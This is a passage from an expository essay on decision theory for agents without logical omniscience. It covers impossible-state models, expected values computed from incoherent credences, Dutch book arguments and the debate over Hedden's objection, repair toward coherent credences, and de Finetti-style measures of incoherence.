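Garber wanted to explain why Einstein became more confident in his 1915 field equations when they accounted for a shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not explain. Astronomers had known about the shift for more than half a century. If evidence e already has probability 1, then the probability of a theory h given e is just the probability of h, so e cannot support h. Garber proposed that Einstein instead learned that h implies e, which a logically omniscient Einstein would have known as soon as he wrote down the equations.

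Garber represents such a discovery by treating "h implies e" as a basic statement with no internal structure, like "it is raining". The states are all the ways of assigning true or false to the basic statements. He compares this to using a hand-held calculator for one problem rather than building a robot that can do all of science. He also requires zero weight on states where h and "h implies e" are both true but e is false. He proves that the agent can satisfy this requirement and still be uncertain about almost every implication. In his numerical example, e has probability 1 and the weights are as follows.

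| | h implies e | h does not imply e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The agent starts with a credence of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 in h. On learning that h implies e, it discards the right-hand column, and its credence in h rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

Garber's agent has a real probability distribution, so its expected values are exactly linear for any quantities defined on these states. But the states contain only the logical relations that someone has put into them, so the agent can give different estimates for two names of the same number. If Z is the same number as X−Y, but "X = 4", "Y = 4" and "Z = 1" are all basic statements, they can be true together, and the agent can estimate X−Y at 0 and Z at 1.

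Suppose the agent then learns that Z equals X−Y and discards every state that conflicts with this. That removes both states in the prime-counting table, so the agent has nothing left to average over. It can learn the equation this way only if it already gave some weight to a state in which the equation holds. For example, it might give weight 0.4 to each of the two impossible states and 0.2 to a state in which X is 6, Y is 5 and Z is 1. Its gap is then 0.8, and discarding the impossible states reduces it to zero.

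*Impossible states at work* (Cozic 2005) shows the same kind of repair for implications. In its example, an agent has credence 3/4 in p but only 3/8 in "p or q", because it puts half its credence on an impossible state in which p is true and "p or q" is false. When the agent learns that p implies "p or q" and discards that state, its credence becomes 1/2 in p and 3/4 in "p or q", so "p or q" is no longer less probable than p.

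### Finding the impossible states in an agent's choices

Garber lets whoever sets up the problem decide which states to include. Economists have tried to infer them from the agent's behaviour. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, considers a choice between $100 and a box. The agent reads on a blackboard that the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and contains $200 otherwise. If the digit is not 1, the box is worth $200 in every logically possible state, so the standard theory predicts that everyone will take it. If an agent takes the $100 instead, Lipman infers that the agent thinks the box might be empty, and adds an impossible state in which it is.

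The data in Lipman's theory are the agent's rankings of options after receiving various pieces of information. If two pieces of information are logically equivalent but lead to different rankings, the agent has not recognised the equivalence, and Lipman adds a state in which one is true and the other is not. He then represents each ranking by expected utility over the enlarged set of states. Each option has its actual payoff in the logically possible states, and a further function, h, assigns its payoff in the impossible ones.

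Suppose that utility is simply money, and let f and g be two options and f−g an option that pays the difference. Lipman's expectation is linear in the payoffs that h assigns, but h can assign f−g a payoff that is not the payoff of f minus that of g. The gap is

Σ μ(w)·[h(f−g)(w) − h(f)(w) + h(g)(w)], summed over the impossible states w,

where μ(w) is the weight of w. This is the additivity gap formula again. Linearity survives if h respects subtraction, but Lipman leaves h unrestricted and suggests restricting it as a topic for further work.

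Lipman uses only rankings that follow consistent information. If someone is told that envelope a holds $10 more than b, b $10 more than c, and c $10 more than a, the three differences add up to $30, although they must add up to zero. Lipman doubts that anyone would have sensible preferences after hearing this.

Lipman's theory also requires that if an agent can learn everything in I′ from information I, and everything in I″ from I′, then it can learn everything in I″ from I. He points out that this excludes an agent with a fixed amount of time, which might be able to complete either step but not both in succession. The agents in this section, which run out of computing time, often have this limitation.

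Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2022) object in *Failures of Contingent Thinking* that Lipman's theory is impractical because nobody could observe an agent's rankings after every possible piece of information. They use bets on statements instead. The agent interprets each statement as true in some set of states, and values a bet at the prize times the weight of the states where it thinks the bet pays. Its interpretation may be illogical, so it can treat "P and Q" as true in a state where it treats P as false.

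The main example is an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Subjects read about Linda, who is outspoken and was concerned with social justice as a student, and 85% of them ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller". Suppose someone values a $1 bet on "feminist" at 50 cents, on "feminist bank teller" at 25 cents and on "bank teller" at 12.5 cents. They might read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist" and "feminist" as "feminist who is not a bank teller". Or they might understand "feminist" correctly but fail to see that a feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

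To distinguish the two, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin offer a bet that pays if *either* "feminist" or "feminist bank teller" is true. Someone who sees that the second implies the first will pay 50 cents, the same as for a bet on "feminist" alone. Someone who thinks the two statements are mutually exclusive will pay 75 cents. In general, an agent perceives that one statement implies another if adding the first as a way to win a bet on the second never changes what the bet is worth to the agent.

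They also prove that an observer can never tell from bets on single statements alone whether an agent reasons badly about logic, or reasons perfectly about logic and badly about probability. The vendor's three estimates were ambiguous in the same way.

The question of linearity arises again for bets with more than one prize. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to three states. It reads P as true in the first two and "not P" as true in the last two, so in the middle state it takes both to be true. One option pays 2 if P is true and 3 if P is false. In the middle state it could pay either, so its expected value could be anything from (2 + 2 + 3)/3 ≈ 2.33 to (2 + 3 + 3)/3 ≈ 2.67. A second option, which pays 3 if P is true and 2 if P is false, has the same range. But the two options together pay 5 in every state, including the middle one.

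If the agent values each option at its worst case, as in one of the two decision rules that Piermont and Zuazo-Garin propose, the options' separate values add up to 4.67, but the options together are worth 5. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin assume additivity only for options whose payoffs rise and fall together. This preserves linearity for two bets on the same side of a question, but not when one option hedges the other.

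### Can impossible states represent anything?

An obvious objection to these accounts is that they let any set of estimates count as expected values. For example, if an agent estimates X at 5, Y at 5 and X−Y at 1,000, those estimates are the expected values under a distribution that puts all its weight on one impossible state in which the three quantities have exactly those values. We therefore learn nothing about the agent by calling its estimates expected values.

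Lipman recognized part of this problem. He requires the logically possible states to have positive weight, and remarks that otherwise his representation would be "almost trivial". But this requirement alone does not constrain the estimates. If the correct state, in which X−Y is 1, has weight 0.01, and an impossible state, in which X−Y is about 1,010, has weight 0.99, the estimate of X−Y is still 1,000. The substantive conditions in Lipman's theorem concern how an agent's rankings after different pieces of information relate to one another. They place almost no limit on any single ranking, so they do not limit the size of the additivity gap.

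Cozic accepts the general point and calls impossible-state models "frameworks, and not theories" of how people think. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, which compares impossible worlds with three other approaches, likewise treats choosing and building a suitable model as a separate problem that researchers have largely ignored.

The objection succeeds against models with no restrictions. It is weaker against Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's theory, which lets the agent misread any statement. The version with ordinary additive weights assumes that the agent still understands what it means for a bet to have two ways of winning. The bet on "feminist" or "feminist bank teller" must then be worth at least 50 cents, the value of the better single bet, and at most 75 cents, the sum of both. Someone who paid 90 cents for it would refute that version, however strangely they read the statements.

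Cozic gets similar results by restricting how "and" and "or" behave in impossible states, while still allowing other logical errors. If "A or B" is true in exactly the states where at least one of A and B is true, then the credence in "A or B" cannot exceed the sum of the credences in A and B. If "A and B" is also true in exactly the states where both are true, the credence in "A or B" equals that sum minus the credence in "A and B", as in ordinary probability.

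The matching restriction for expected values requires subtraction to be correct in every state, including the impossible ones. This makes every additivity gap zero and still allows the agent to be uncertain about the digits of pi. But the prime-counting agent could then no longer give X − Y the value 1 when X and Y are both 4. To use its shortcut, it would have to change its estimate of X or Y, and to do that well it would have to work out which was wrong.

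## Computing an expectation from credences that do not add up

A bounded agent cannot always check its credences for coherence, so it will often have to act on credences that match no probability distribution. It can still put them into a formula for expected value, but the result can depend on which formula it uses, even among formulas that are equivalent for any probability distribution.

### Three formulas and three answers

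Suppose X is 0, 1 or 2. An agent has credences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 in these values, which add up to 1.1. It also has credence 0.7 that X exceeds 0 and credence 0.35 that X exceeds 1.

The agent multiplies each value by its credence, adds the products, and gets 0 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.2.

Summing over thresholds adds the credence that X exceeds 0 to the credence that X exceeds 1, which gives 0.7 + 0.35 = 1.05. For a probability distribution, this sum is the ordinary expected value, because 2 exceeds both thresholds and its probability is therefore counted twice.

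The agent could also normalise the three credences by dividing each by their sum, 1.1. Summing over values then gives an expectation of 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09.

The first two answers differ by 0.15, for two reasons. X exceeds 0 when it is 1 or 2, so the agent's credence in "X exceeds 0" should be 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, but it is 0.7, which is 0.1 too low. "X exceeds 1" is true exactly when X is 2, but the agent gives the first statement credence 0.35 and the second 0.4, which accounts for the other 0.05. If the agent noticed that these two statements are equivalent and gave both credence 0.4, the threshold sum would be 1.1, still less than 1.2.

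Adding 1 to X should add 1 to its expected value.

| Formula | X | X + 1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over values | 1.20 | 2.30 | 1.10 |
| Sum over thresholds | 1.05 | 2.05 | 1 |
| Normalise, then sum over values | 1.09 | 2.09 | 1 |

In the top row, the extra 1 is multiplied by each of the three credences, which add up to 1.1. In the threshold sum, the only new term is the credence that X + 1 exceeds 0, which is 1 because the agent is certain of it.

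The agent values the constant 1 on its own at 1, since the constant has only one possible value. The top row therefore has an additivity gap of 0.1. There would be no gap if the agent also split the constant into the cases X = 0, X = 1 and X = 2, because it would then value the constant at 1.1. A list of cases, exactly one of which must hold, is called a partition.

### How the partition changes the answer

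Pruss (2019), in *Expected utility and inconsistent credences*, gives an extreme example. An agent has credence 0.01 in heads, 0.01 in tails and 1 in "heads or tails". Suppose it computes expectations by multiplying each possible payoff by its credence in getting that payoff, then adding the results. A guaranteed $100 is then worth $100, but a ticket that pays $99 on heads and $101 on tails is worth only $0.99 + $1.01 = $2. (Pruss's post mistakenly says $1.) Each payoff has changed by only $1, but because the two payoffs now differ, the agent has to use its credences in heads and tails separately.

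The partition can also change which option looks best. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, describes someone with these credences about tomorrow's weather:

| | Windy | Not windy | Windy or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| No rain | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

He must pay £4 for a bet that returns £10 if it rains, or £4 for a bet that returns £10 if it doesn't. Either way he gains £6 or loses £4. Using the two cases in the last column, the bet on rain is worth 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2 and the bet against it is worth 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. With the four finer cases, rain has a total weight of 0.4 and the values are reversed. (Pettigrew's draft has the two verdicts the wrong way round.)

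One way to settle this is to use the coarsest partition on which the payoffs are constant, here rain and no rain. Pruss (2014) considers this rule for a single bet and, for comparing several bets, suggests the coarsest partition on which every bet's payoff is constant. But then adding a bet that always loses money can change which bet is best. Suppose a bookie also offers, for £4, a bet that returns £1 if it is windy. Its payoff depends on the wind, so the comparison now needs all four cases. The bet against rain becomes the best of the three, although it was worse than the bet on rain when there were only two.

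### Hedden's objection to the Dutch book argument

The standard Dutch book argument assumes that an agent with credence 0.6 in A will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if A is true. If its credence in not-A is also 0.6, it will then accept a Dutch book.

Hedden rejects this assumption in a chapter of *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012) that became the article "Incoherence without Exploitability" (2013). Hedden thinks an agent should judge a bet as it judges any other action, by weighting each outcome by the agent's credence in it. At a price of 60 cents, the bet on A gains the agent 40 cents if A is true and loses it 60 cents if A is false. With credence 0.6 in both A and not-A, the agent values the bet at 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.12 and refuses it. The agent will pay at most 50 cents for either the bet on A or the bet on not-A, so the bookie cannot make a profit by selling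 it both.

The usual calculation gives a different answer because it never uses the agent's credence in not-A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version weights losing by 1 minus the credence in A, which is 0.4, so the bet is fair at 60 cents. On Hedden's formula, the fair price of a $1 bet on A is c(A)/(c(A) + c(not-A)), where c is the agent's credence. This equals c(A) only if the two credences add up to 1.

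Hedden defends taking an expectation with credences that aren't probabilities, on the grounds that the formula still produces a number and that weighting outcomes by one's confidence in them is just as sensible for an incoherent agent as for a coherent one. Hedden says the number could be called "schmexpected utility" if the usual name is reserved for coherent agents.

Some incoherent agents cannot be exploited under this rule. In Hedden's example there are three possible states, and the agent has credence 0.7 in the first, 0.8 in "first or second", 0.8 in "first or third", 0.9 in "first, second or third", and 0 in everything else. Every statement that is true in the first state has positive credence, and its negation has credence 0. So if a bet loses money in the first state, gains in the other states get zero weight, and the agent refuses the bet. A Dutch book loses money in every state,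 including the first, so the agent never accepts one.

Wroński and Godziszewski (2017), in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, prove that Hedden's fair prices protect an agent from exploitation only when the prices themselves obey the laws of probability. Their example is an agent with credence 1/3 in each of three states and 1/2 in each pair of states. Its fair price for a $1 bet is (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 40 cents on one state and 60 cents on a pair. A bookie can sell the agent bets on the first and second states for 80 cents in total and buy a bet on "first or second" from it for 60 cents. The payouts cancel, so the agent loses 20 cents whichever state is actual.

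Wroński and Godziszewski also present a puzzle about linearity. If a fair bet has an expected value of 0, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, then any collection of fair bets is fair and Dutch books are impossible. But the agent who lost 20 cents is a counterexample. The argument fails because the agent valued each bet on a different partition, into winning and losing that bet, so the three values do not share a set of weights.

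The agent could avoid this by always summing over the finest partition, here the three states. Its valuations would then be linear, even if its credences in the states did not add up to 1, because it would weight every bet's payoffs by the same credences. It also could not be Dutch-booked, so long as no credence is negative and at least one is positive. Bets it valued at 0 or more would add up to a package it valued at 0 or more, but it would value any package that lost money in every state at less than 0.

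In practice, this is the same as normalising. The agent with credences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 values X at 1.2, but it also values a price of q at 1.1q, so the most it will pay is 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09. Its decisions don't depend on its credences in anything broader than a single state. Wroński and Godziszewski reject the method for this reason. They argue that someone betting on "first or second" should consider how likely that statement is, and that the bettor's credences in its parts are irrelevant. They admit that this is debatable.

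### Pettigrew's reply

Pettigrew defends the Dutch book argument in two ways. In the more conciliatory one, he says an incoherent agent may rationally set its price for a bet either by its credence or by Hedden's formula. On this view, credences that *permit* a sure loss are irrational, even if they do not require one.

Pettigrew finds intuitions on both sides. The standard account requires someone with credence 0.99 in a statement and 0.99 in its negation to pay £98 for a £100 bet on the statement, which would be foolish, and this favours Hedden. The intuition against Hedden comes from the case of Dima and Esther, who both have credence 0 that it will stay dry. Dima has credence 0.01 in rain and Esther has credence 0.99. On Hedden's formula the fair price of a £1 bet on rain is £1 for both of them, since 0.01/0.01 and 0.99/0.99 are both 1. But surely Dima may refuse to pay 99 pence for a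 bet on something she thinks has a 1% chance of happening.

The other reply accepts Hedden's formula and shows that it leads to a different kind of mistake. One option *dominates* another if it is better in every state. Pettigrew gives Hedden's unexploitable agent the choice between F and G.

| | First state | Second state | Third state | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 78 | 77 | 77 | 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6 |
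| G | 74 | 74 | 75 | 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2 |

F dominates G, but the agent prefers G. G pays the same in the first two states, so the agent uses its credence of 0.8 in "first or second". F pays different amounts in them, so the agent uses its credence of 0.7 in the first. The agent with credence 0.6 in both A and not-A makes the same mistake. If it is certain that one of them is true, it values a guaranteed $110 at $110. But if a ticket pays $100 when A is true and $101 when A is false, the agent values it at 0.6 × $100 + 0.6 × $101 = $120.60.

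Pettigrew proves that this can happen to any agent whose credences have different totals on two partitions. If the totals are x and y, with x < y, the agent can face two options, F and G. F has a slightly different payoff in each case of the first partition, all just under y. G has a slightly different payoff in each case of the second partition, all just over x. F dominates G, but the agent values F at less than xy and G at more than xy. The only agents who always prefer the dominating option are those whose credences are a probability distribution multiplied by a constant M, where 0 < M ≤ 1.

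Hedden had come close to this conclusion in a footnote about an agent who has credence 0.2 in each of three exclusive cases but 0.8 in "second or third". An action that gains 3 in the first case and loses 1 otherwise is worth 0.2 if the agent counts the three cases separately and −0.2 if the agent combines the second and third. Hedden says that such credences are irrational because they commit the agent both to acting and to not acting.

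Pettigrew appeals to the intuition about Dima and Esther to rule out values of M below 1. If an agent has credence 0.9 in a certain truth and 0 in its negation, it should sell a £1 bet on that truth for 90 pence, which guarantees a loss of 10 pence. I find this step weaker than the theorem. An agent that multiplies every value by 0.9 makes the same choices as a coherent agent, and someone who accepts Hedden's formula will say that the fair price is 0.9/0.9 = £1. Wroński and Godziszewski think it is a mere convention to assign probability 1 to a certain truth. For Pettigrew, 1 stands for the highest confidence anyone can have, so a lower credence in a certain truth is a real lack of confidence.

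In a master's thesis listed in the University of Salzburg's *Graduates (MA Philosophy)* (2021), Nina Abesadze also concluded that Hedden's objection fails, but that the way it fails clarifies what the Dutch book argument can show.

A defender of Hedden could avoid Pettigrew's theorem by using the finest partition for both options. F would still be worth 54.6, but G would fall to 0.7 × 74 = 51.8. However, the agent would then choose as if it had repaired its credences in the three states by normalising them.

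### Valuing options by thresholds

Pruss defends a rule that uses incoherent credences without first making them coherent. The agent starts with an option's lowest payoff, then adds each possible increase multiplied by the agent's credence of receiving it. Under this rule, the ticket that pays $99 or $101 is worth $99 + 0.01 × $2 = $99.02, close to a guaranteed $100.

In *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, Pruss considers agents with credence 1 in what is certain and 0 in what is impossible. Their valuations by this rule always respect dominance exactly when their credences are monotone, meaning that no statement has a higher credence than any statement it implies. This is because if F dominates G, then F exceeds any given threshold whenever G does. Monotonicity is much weaker than coherence; for example, credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A satisfy it.

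The resulting expectation is not additive. The agent with those credences values a $1 bet on A at 60 cents, a $1 bet on not-A at 60 cents, and the two together at $1. If it valued each bet on its own, it would pay $1.20 for the pair, so it has to take account of the bets it already holds. After paying 60 cents for the first, it will pay at most 40 cents for the second. An agent that does this is never vulnerable to a Dutch book, because the value of its holdings starts at 0, no bet it accepts can lower that value, and a sure loss is worth less than 0.

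An agent that considers its past bets can still end up with less than it could have had for certain. *A problem for Level Set Integrals* (Pruss 2020) describes an agent with credence 1/4 in heads, 1/4 in tails and 1 in "heads or tails". The agent first chooses between $1 and a ticket that pays $3 if the coin lands heads. It values the ticket at 75 cents, so it takes the dollar. It then chooses between another $1 and a ticket that pays $3 if the same coin lands tails. Including the dollar it already has, it values its total at 1 + 3 × 1/4 = $1.75 with the ticket and $2 with the second dollar, so it takes the dollar. It ends up with $2, but the two tickets together would have paid $3 for certain.

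An agent that knew both choices in advance would compare all four combinations and take the two tickets. Pruss compares this to a chess player who sacrifices a knight to win a rook, and doubts that the problem matters much, since it requires future offers that are unknown but do not depend on earlier choices. Such situations seem fairly ordinary to me, since a shopkeeper who accepts or declines deals as they arrive is often in one. A coherent agent can take the better option each time without knowing what comes next, because linearity guarantees that these choices together give the best total.

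A commenter on Pruss's post also raised a practical difficulty. The rule requires a credence for every set of outcomes, and a coin toss with a die roll has 12 outcomes and therefore 2^12 = 4,096 sets.

### Moving to the nearest coherent credences

The same commenter had earlier asked Pruss whether someone who knows their credences are inconsistent would do better to reconcile them before calculating. The usual proposal is to replace them with the nearest coherent credences, which requires a measure of distance.

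*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew 2017) compares two ways to measure how much credences on a partition change when they are made to add up to 1. Minimising squared distance, the sum of the squared changes, adds the same amount to every credence, provided that none becomes negative. Minimising a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplies every credence by the same factor, which normalises them. In Pettigrew's example, Amira has credence 0.5 that the next flu pandemic will occur in 2019 and 0.1 that it won't. The first method changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, and the second to 0.83 and 0.17.

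*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) extends this to statements that overlap. Hess and Levine prove that, for a broad class of distance measures, exactly one set of coherent credences is nearest, provided at least one coherent set is a finite distance away. One measure they study, which applies the Kullback–Leibler divergence to each statement and its negation, would move Amira's credences to 0.75 and 0.25.

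Minimizing squared distance lowers the credences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 held by the agent estimating X by 1/30 each, which gives an expected value of 1.1. If the repair also includes the credences of 0.7 and 0.35 about thresholds, the nearest coherent credences in the values 0, 1 and 2 are about 0.281, 0.363 and 0.356, and the expected value is 1.075. Summing over values and summing over thresholds then agree, but the result still depends on the distance measure and on which credences the agent includes. For example, listing the same statement twice under different names doubles its weight.

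The best argument for repair is that it improves accuracy. Suppose the agent with credence 0.6 in both A and not-A pays a penalty equal to the sum of the squared errors of its credences. The penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether A is true or false. Moving both credences to 0.5 lowers it to 0.5 in either case. Hess and Levine describe a theorem by Predd and colleagues that extends this result to every *proper* scoring rule, meaning a rule under which someone who thinks an event has probability p minimises their expected penalty only by reporting p. Each proper rule has a matching distance measure, and moving to the nearest coherent credences by that measure reduces the penalty by at least the distance moved, whatever happens.

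Pruss thinks this argument should not persuade someone who already values options by thresholds. Proper scoring rules are defended on the ground that a person with reasonable credences should not prefer to replace them without new evidence. Someone who considers some incoherent credences reasonable will want the same to hold for those. But by the theorem, coherent credences score better in every state, and the threshold rule respects dominance, so a person with the incoherent credences would prefer to replace them. Someone who values options by thresholds can therefore reject the assumptions about scoring that lead to the theorem. This reply is consistent, but anyone who is content to measure error by squared distance, as forecasters often are, has no reason to adopt it.

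An agent can benefit from a partial repair. Julia Staffel has argued that some small moves towards coherence are guaranteed both to make credences more accurate and to reduce how much a bookie can extract. For example, lowering both credences from 0.6 to 0.55 reduces the squared penalty from 0.52 to 0.505. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, thinks Staffel's argument needs a small change. De Bona and Staffel (2021) apply a related idea to learning. They propose that an incoherent agent should avoid a plan for responding to evidence if the plan would increase its possible sure loss. An agent can follow this advice without first becoming coherent.

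Pruss agreed with the commenter that an agent should reconcile credences it knows to be inconsistent, but asked what it should do if it does not know they are inconsistent. To find the nearest coherent credences, the agent needs to know which combinations of statements are possible. If it has not noticed that "X exceeds 1" and "X is 2" are the same statement, it can still have different credences in them after adjusting its credences, which will be coherent only relative to its mistaken list of possibilities.

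## Taking expected values as basic judgments

An agent with incoherent credences gets different expected values from different formulas. It can avoid choosing a formula by taking expected values as basic instead of computing them from credences. Bruno de Finetti built his theory of probability this way. His agent first names a fair price, or prevision, for each uncertain quantity. Its probability for a statement is then the price it names for a quantity that is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

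### Linearity from fair prices

*Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) presents de Finetti's theory as a game. The agent announces a price p(X) for each quantity X on a list. An opponent then picks a number α for each quantity, and the agent receives α(X − p(X)). The agent buys X for p(X) if α is 1 and sells X for p(X) if α is −1. The prices are incoherent if the opponent can pick numbers that guarantee the agent a loss.

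Hedden objected that an agent need not trade at its credences. This objection is weaker here, because the price is the agent's basic judgment and does not come from a credence.

Alice and Bob separately valued X at 40 and Y at 54, but a direct comparison gave 5 for X−Y. Suppose an agent names all three figures as prices in dollars. The opponent arranges three trades, and the table shows what the agent gains in two possible cases.

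| Trade | If X = 50 and Y = 45 | If X = 20 and Y = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent buys X−Y for 5 | 0 | −45 |
| Agent sells X for 40 | −10 | 20 |
| Agent buys Y for 54 | −9 | 6 |
| Total | −19 | −19 |

The payouts cancel whatever X and Y turn out to be, so the agent's loss depends only on the prices and equals the additivity gap, p(X−Y) − p(X) + p(Y). If the gap is negative, the opponent reverses all three trades. An agent can therefore avoid a sure loss only if p(X−Y) = p(X) − p(Y).

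Similar trades establish the other two properties of expected value. An agent that prices a guaranteed $100 at $90 will sell it for $90 and lose $10. An agent that prices X above Y, when X is never worth more than Y, will buy X, sell Y and lose at least the difference in price. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, calls such facts about the value of contracts obvious, but remarkable because de Finetti could base the whole theory of personal probability on them. De Finetti proved that prices are coherent exactly when they are all expected values under one probability distribution.

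The theory does not require an agent to have a full set of probabilities. An agent that prices a $1 bet on A at 50 cents and a $1 bet on B at 50 cents must price the pair at $1. But it may price a $1 bet on "A and B" anywhere from 0 to 50 cents, or leave it unpriced. The prices of quantities determine the prices of their sums and differences, but generally not those of their logical combinations.

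An agent also doesn't have to check every sum. Principi, Wakker and Wang (2024) prove in *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* that, with finitely many states, if expected values add for all pairs that vary in opposite directions, they add for all pairs. To see why, suppose X and Y rise and fall together, as the values of Alice's and Bob's projects do when the worth of carbon changes.

1. Y and −Y vary in opposite directions and add up to 0, so p(−Y) = −p(Y).
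2. X+Y and −Y also vary in opposite directions, and they add up to X, so p(X) = p(X+Y) + p(−Y).
3. Substituting the first equation into the second gives p(X+Y) = p(X) + p(Y).

Any other pair can be split into pieces that vary either together or in opposite directions. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's theory requires additivity only for options that rise and fall together, so it allows additivity gaps. Requiring additivity only for options that move in opposite directions would rule them out. The critical cases are hedges such as X and −Y, where X and Y are similar options. In these cases, direct comparison also improves most on separate estimation.

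### When the agent has not noticed the relation

The opponent profits only because the contract for X−Y pays exactly what the contract for X pays, minus what the contract for Y pays. This is obvious if the terms are "collect the payout of X and hand over the payout of Y", but harder to see if they describe the same number in another way.

The prime-counting agent estimated X and Y at 5 each and Z at 1, although Z equals X−Y. If the agent buys Z for 1, sells X for 5 and buys Y for 5, it ends up with Z − X + Y − 1, which is a loss of 1.

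An agent that has not noticed that Z equals X−Y will not see a sure loss in these trades. It thinks X and Y might both be 4 while Z is 1, and it would then break even. It would gain 2 if Y were 6 instead. So the argument for linearity gives this agent no reason to change its prices until it learns of the equality, although an opponent who already knows it can take the agent's money.

De Finetti's theory counts only logically possible states, so even a single price for a digit of pi can be incoherent. Seidenfeld and colleagues use the sixth decimal digit, which is 2. An agent that buys a contract for $4.50 that pays the digit in dollars is certain to lose $2.50, and the only coherent price is $2.

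### Ways to allow doubt about pi

Savage complained that the theory of personal probability requires a person to compute remote digits of pi. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane discussed this complaint in a 2012 article, *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?*. Their 2019 presentation compares three responses to it.

One response is to weaken the rules about which logical relations the agent must respect. Garber left some implications unanalysed, and Haim Gaifman restricted the rules of inference, so that logically equivalent statements need not have equal probability. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that a real person's reasoning need not match any such set of rules, since someone can know a deep theorem and still miss an easy consequence of two things they believe. They also object that none of these proposals includes a theory of how the agent should make decisions.

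Hacking's proposal avoids the first objection because it constrains the agent only by what the agent knows. Seidenfeld and colleagues ask what remains of the distinction between coherent and incoherent prices under this proposal. The distinction survives, but whether prices count as coherent now depends on what the agent has noticed.

Another response uses I. J. Good's idea of a statistician whose assistant, the "stooge", sees all the data and passes on only part of it. In Seidenfeld and colleagues' example, a point lands at random in a circle with an inscribed square, and the probability that it lands in the square is 2/π. A statistician who knows only that π begins 3.14159 can calculate this probability as 0.6366, but cannot tell whether its fifth decimal digit is 1 or 2. She therefore does not know whether to pay $0.63662 for a $1 bet on the square, even though she knows the exact formula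 for her probability.

The stooge draws 10^16 random points and tells her that a fraction 0.63661977236 of them fell in a certain region, without telling her that the region is the square. As far as she has been told, the region's share of the circle could be any number from 0 to 1, so she can coherently treat it as unknown. By ordinary Bayesian reasoning, she becomes more than 99.9% confident that the share lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The stooge, who knows that the share is 2/π, can then report that she assigns a probability of at least 99.9% to the sixth decimal digit of pi being 2.

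The method works only while the statistician does not know what she is estimating. If she knew that the region was the square, its share would be a constant and her uncertainty would be incoherent again. To choose a suitable substitute, the stooge needs her to state exactly which mathematical facts she knows and which she has overlooked, and Seidenfeld and colleagues also doubt that she could do this.

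### Measuring incoherence

Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer to concede that doubt about mathematics is incoherent and look for ways to keep the incoherence small. This requires a measure of how incoherent a set of prices is. The size of the sure loss is not a suitable measure, because an opponent can double the loss by doubling every trade. In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) had already divided the sure loss by the size of the trades, measured from the agent's side, the opponent's side or a neutral position.

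Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and an agent will pay 60, 70 and 20 cents for $1 bets on them. If it buys all three, it pays $1.50 and gets back $1, so it is sure to lose 50 cents. The most it could lose on each bet, taken separately, adds up to $1.50. Its *rate of loss* is the sure loss divided by this total, and no other combination of bets gives a higher rate. The opponent's *rate of gain* is the same sure loss divided by the total of the most the opponent could lose on each bet.

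| Bets the agent buys | Sure loss | Agent's possible losses | Rate of loss | Opponent's possible losses | Rate of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1/3 | 1.50 | 1/3 |
| The first two | 0.30 | 1.30 | 3/13 | 0.70 | 3/7 |

The opponent gets a better rate by leaving out the third bet, on which it would risk 80 cents to win 20.

Neither rate is much use for the digits of pi. An agent that pays $2.01 for the sixth digit is sure to lose one cent, which is also the most it can lose, so its rate of loss is 1. An agent that pays $9 has the same rate, even though it loses $7. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore use the neutral measure, which divides the sure loss by the number of units traded. Under this measure, the incoherence of a price for a constant is its distance from the true value, which is 0.01 for the first agent and 7 for the second.

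The neutral measure also applies to additivity gaps. The agent lost $19 on the three trades in X, Y and X−Y, which totaled three units, so it lost about $6.33 per unit. If nothing else restricts the values of X and Y, the opponent can't force a larger loss per unit, so the agent's incoherence is one third of its additivity gap.

Philosophers have proposed several measures of incoherence, and the choice among them matters. Julia Staffel compares them in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* and favours one Dutch book measure, along with a matching measure of the distance to the nearest coherent credences.

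### Setting a new price from an incoherent position

An agent that cannot remove its incoherence can still avoid adding to it. Seidenfeld and colleagues consider an agent with prices for bets on several cases, exactly one of which must hold, that now has to price a quantity X. Let q be the sum of its prices for the cases, and let μ be the sum of each value of X multiplied by the price of the corresponding case. They prove that if q is above 1, the agent's rate of loss does not rise so long as p(X) is between

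μ − (q−1)·(highest value of X) and μ − (q−1)·(lowest value of X),

and also lies within the range of X itself.

The earlier agent had credences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 in X being 0, 1 and 2, which sum to 1.1 instead of 1. If it treats these as prices, q is 1.1 and μ is 1.2, so it can price X anywhere from 1.00 to 1.20. Summing over values gave 1.2, summing over thresholds gave 1.05 and normalising gave about 1.09, all within this range. An agent that sets prices directly does not have to decide which formula is correct. It can use whatever else it knows about X to choose a price within the range.

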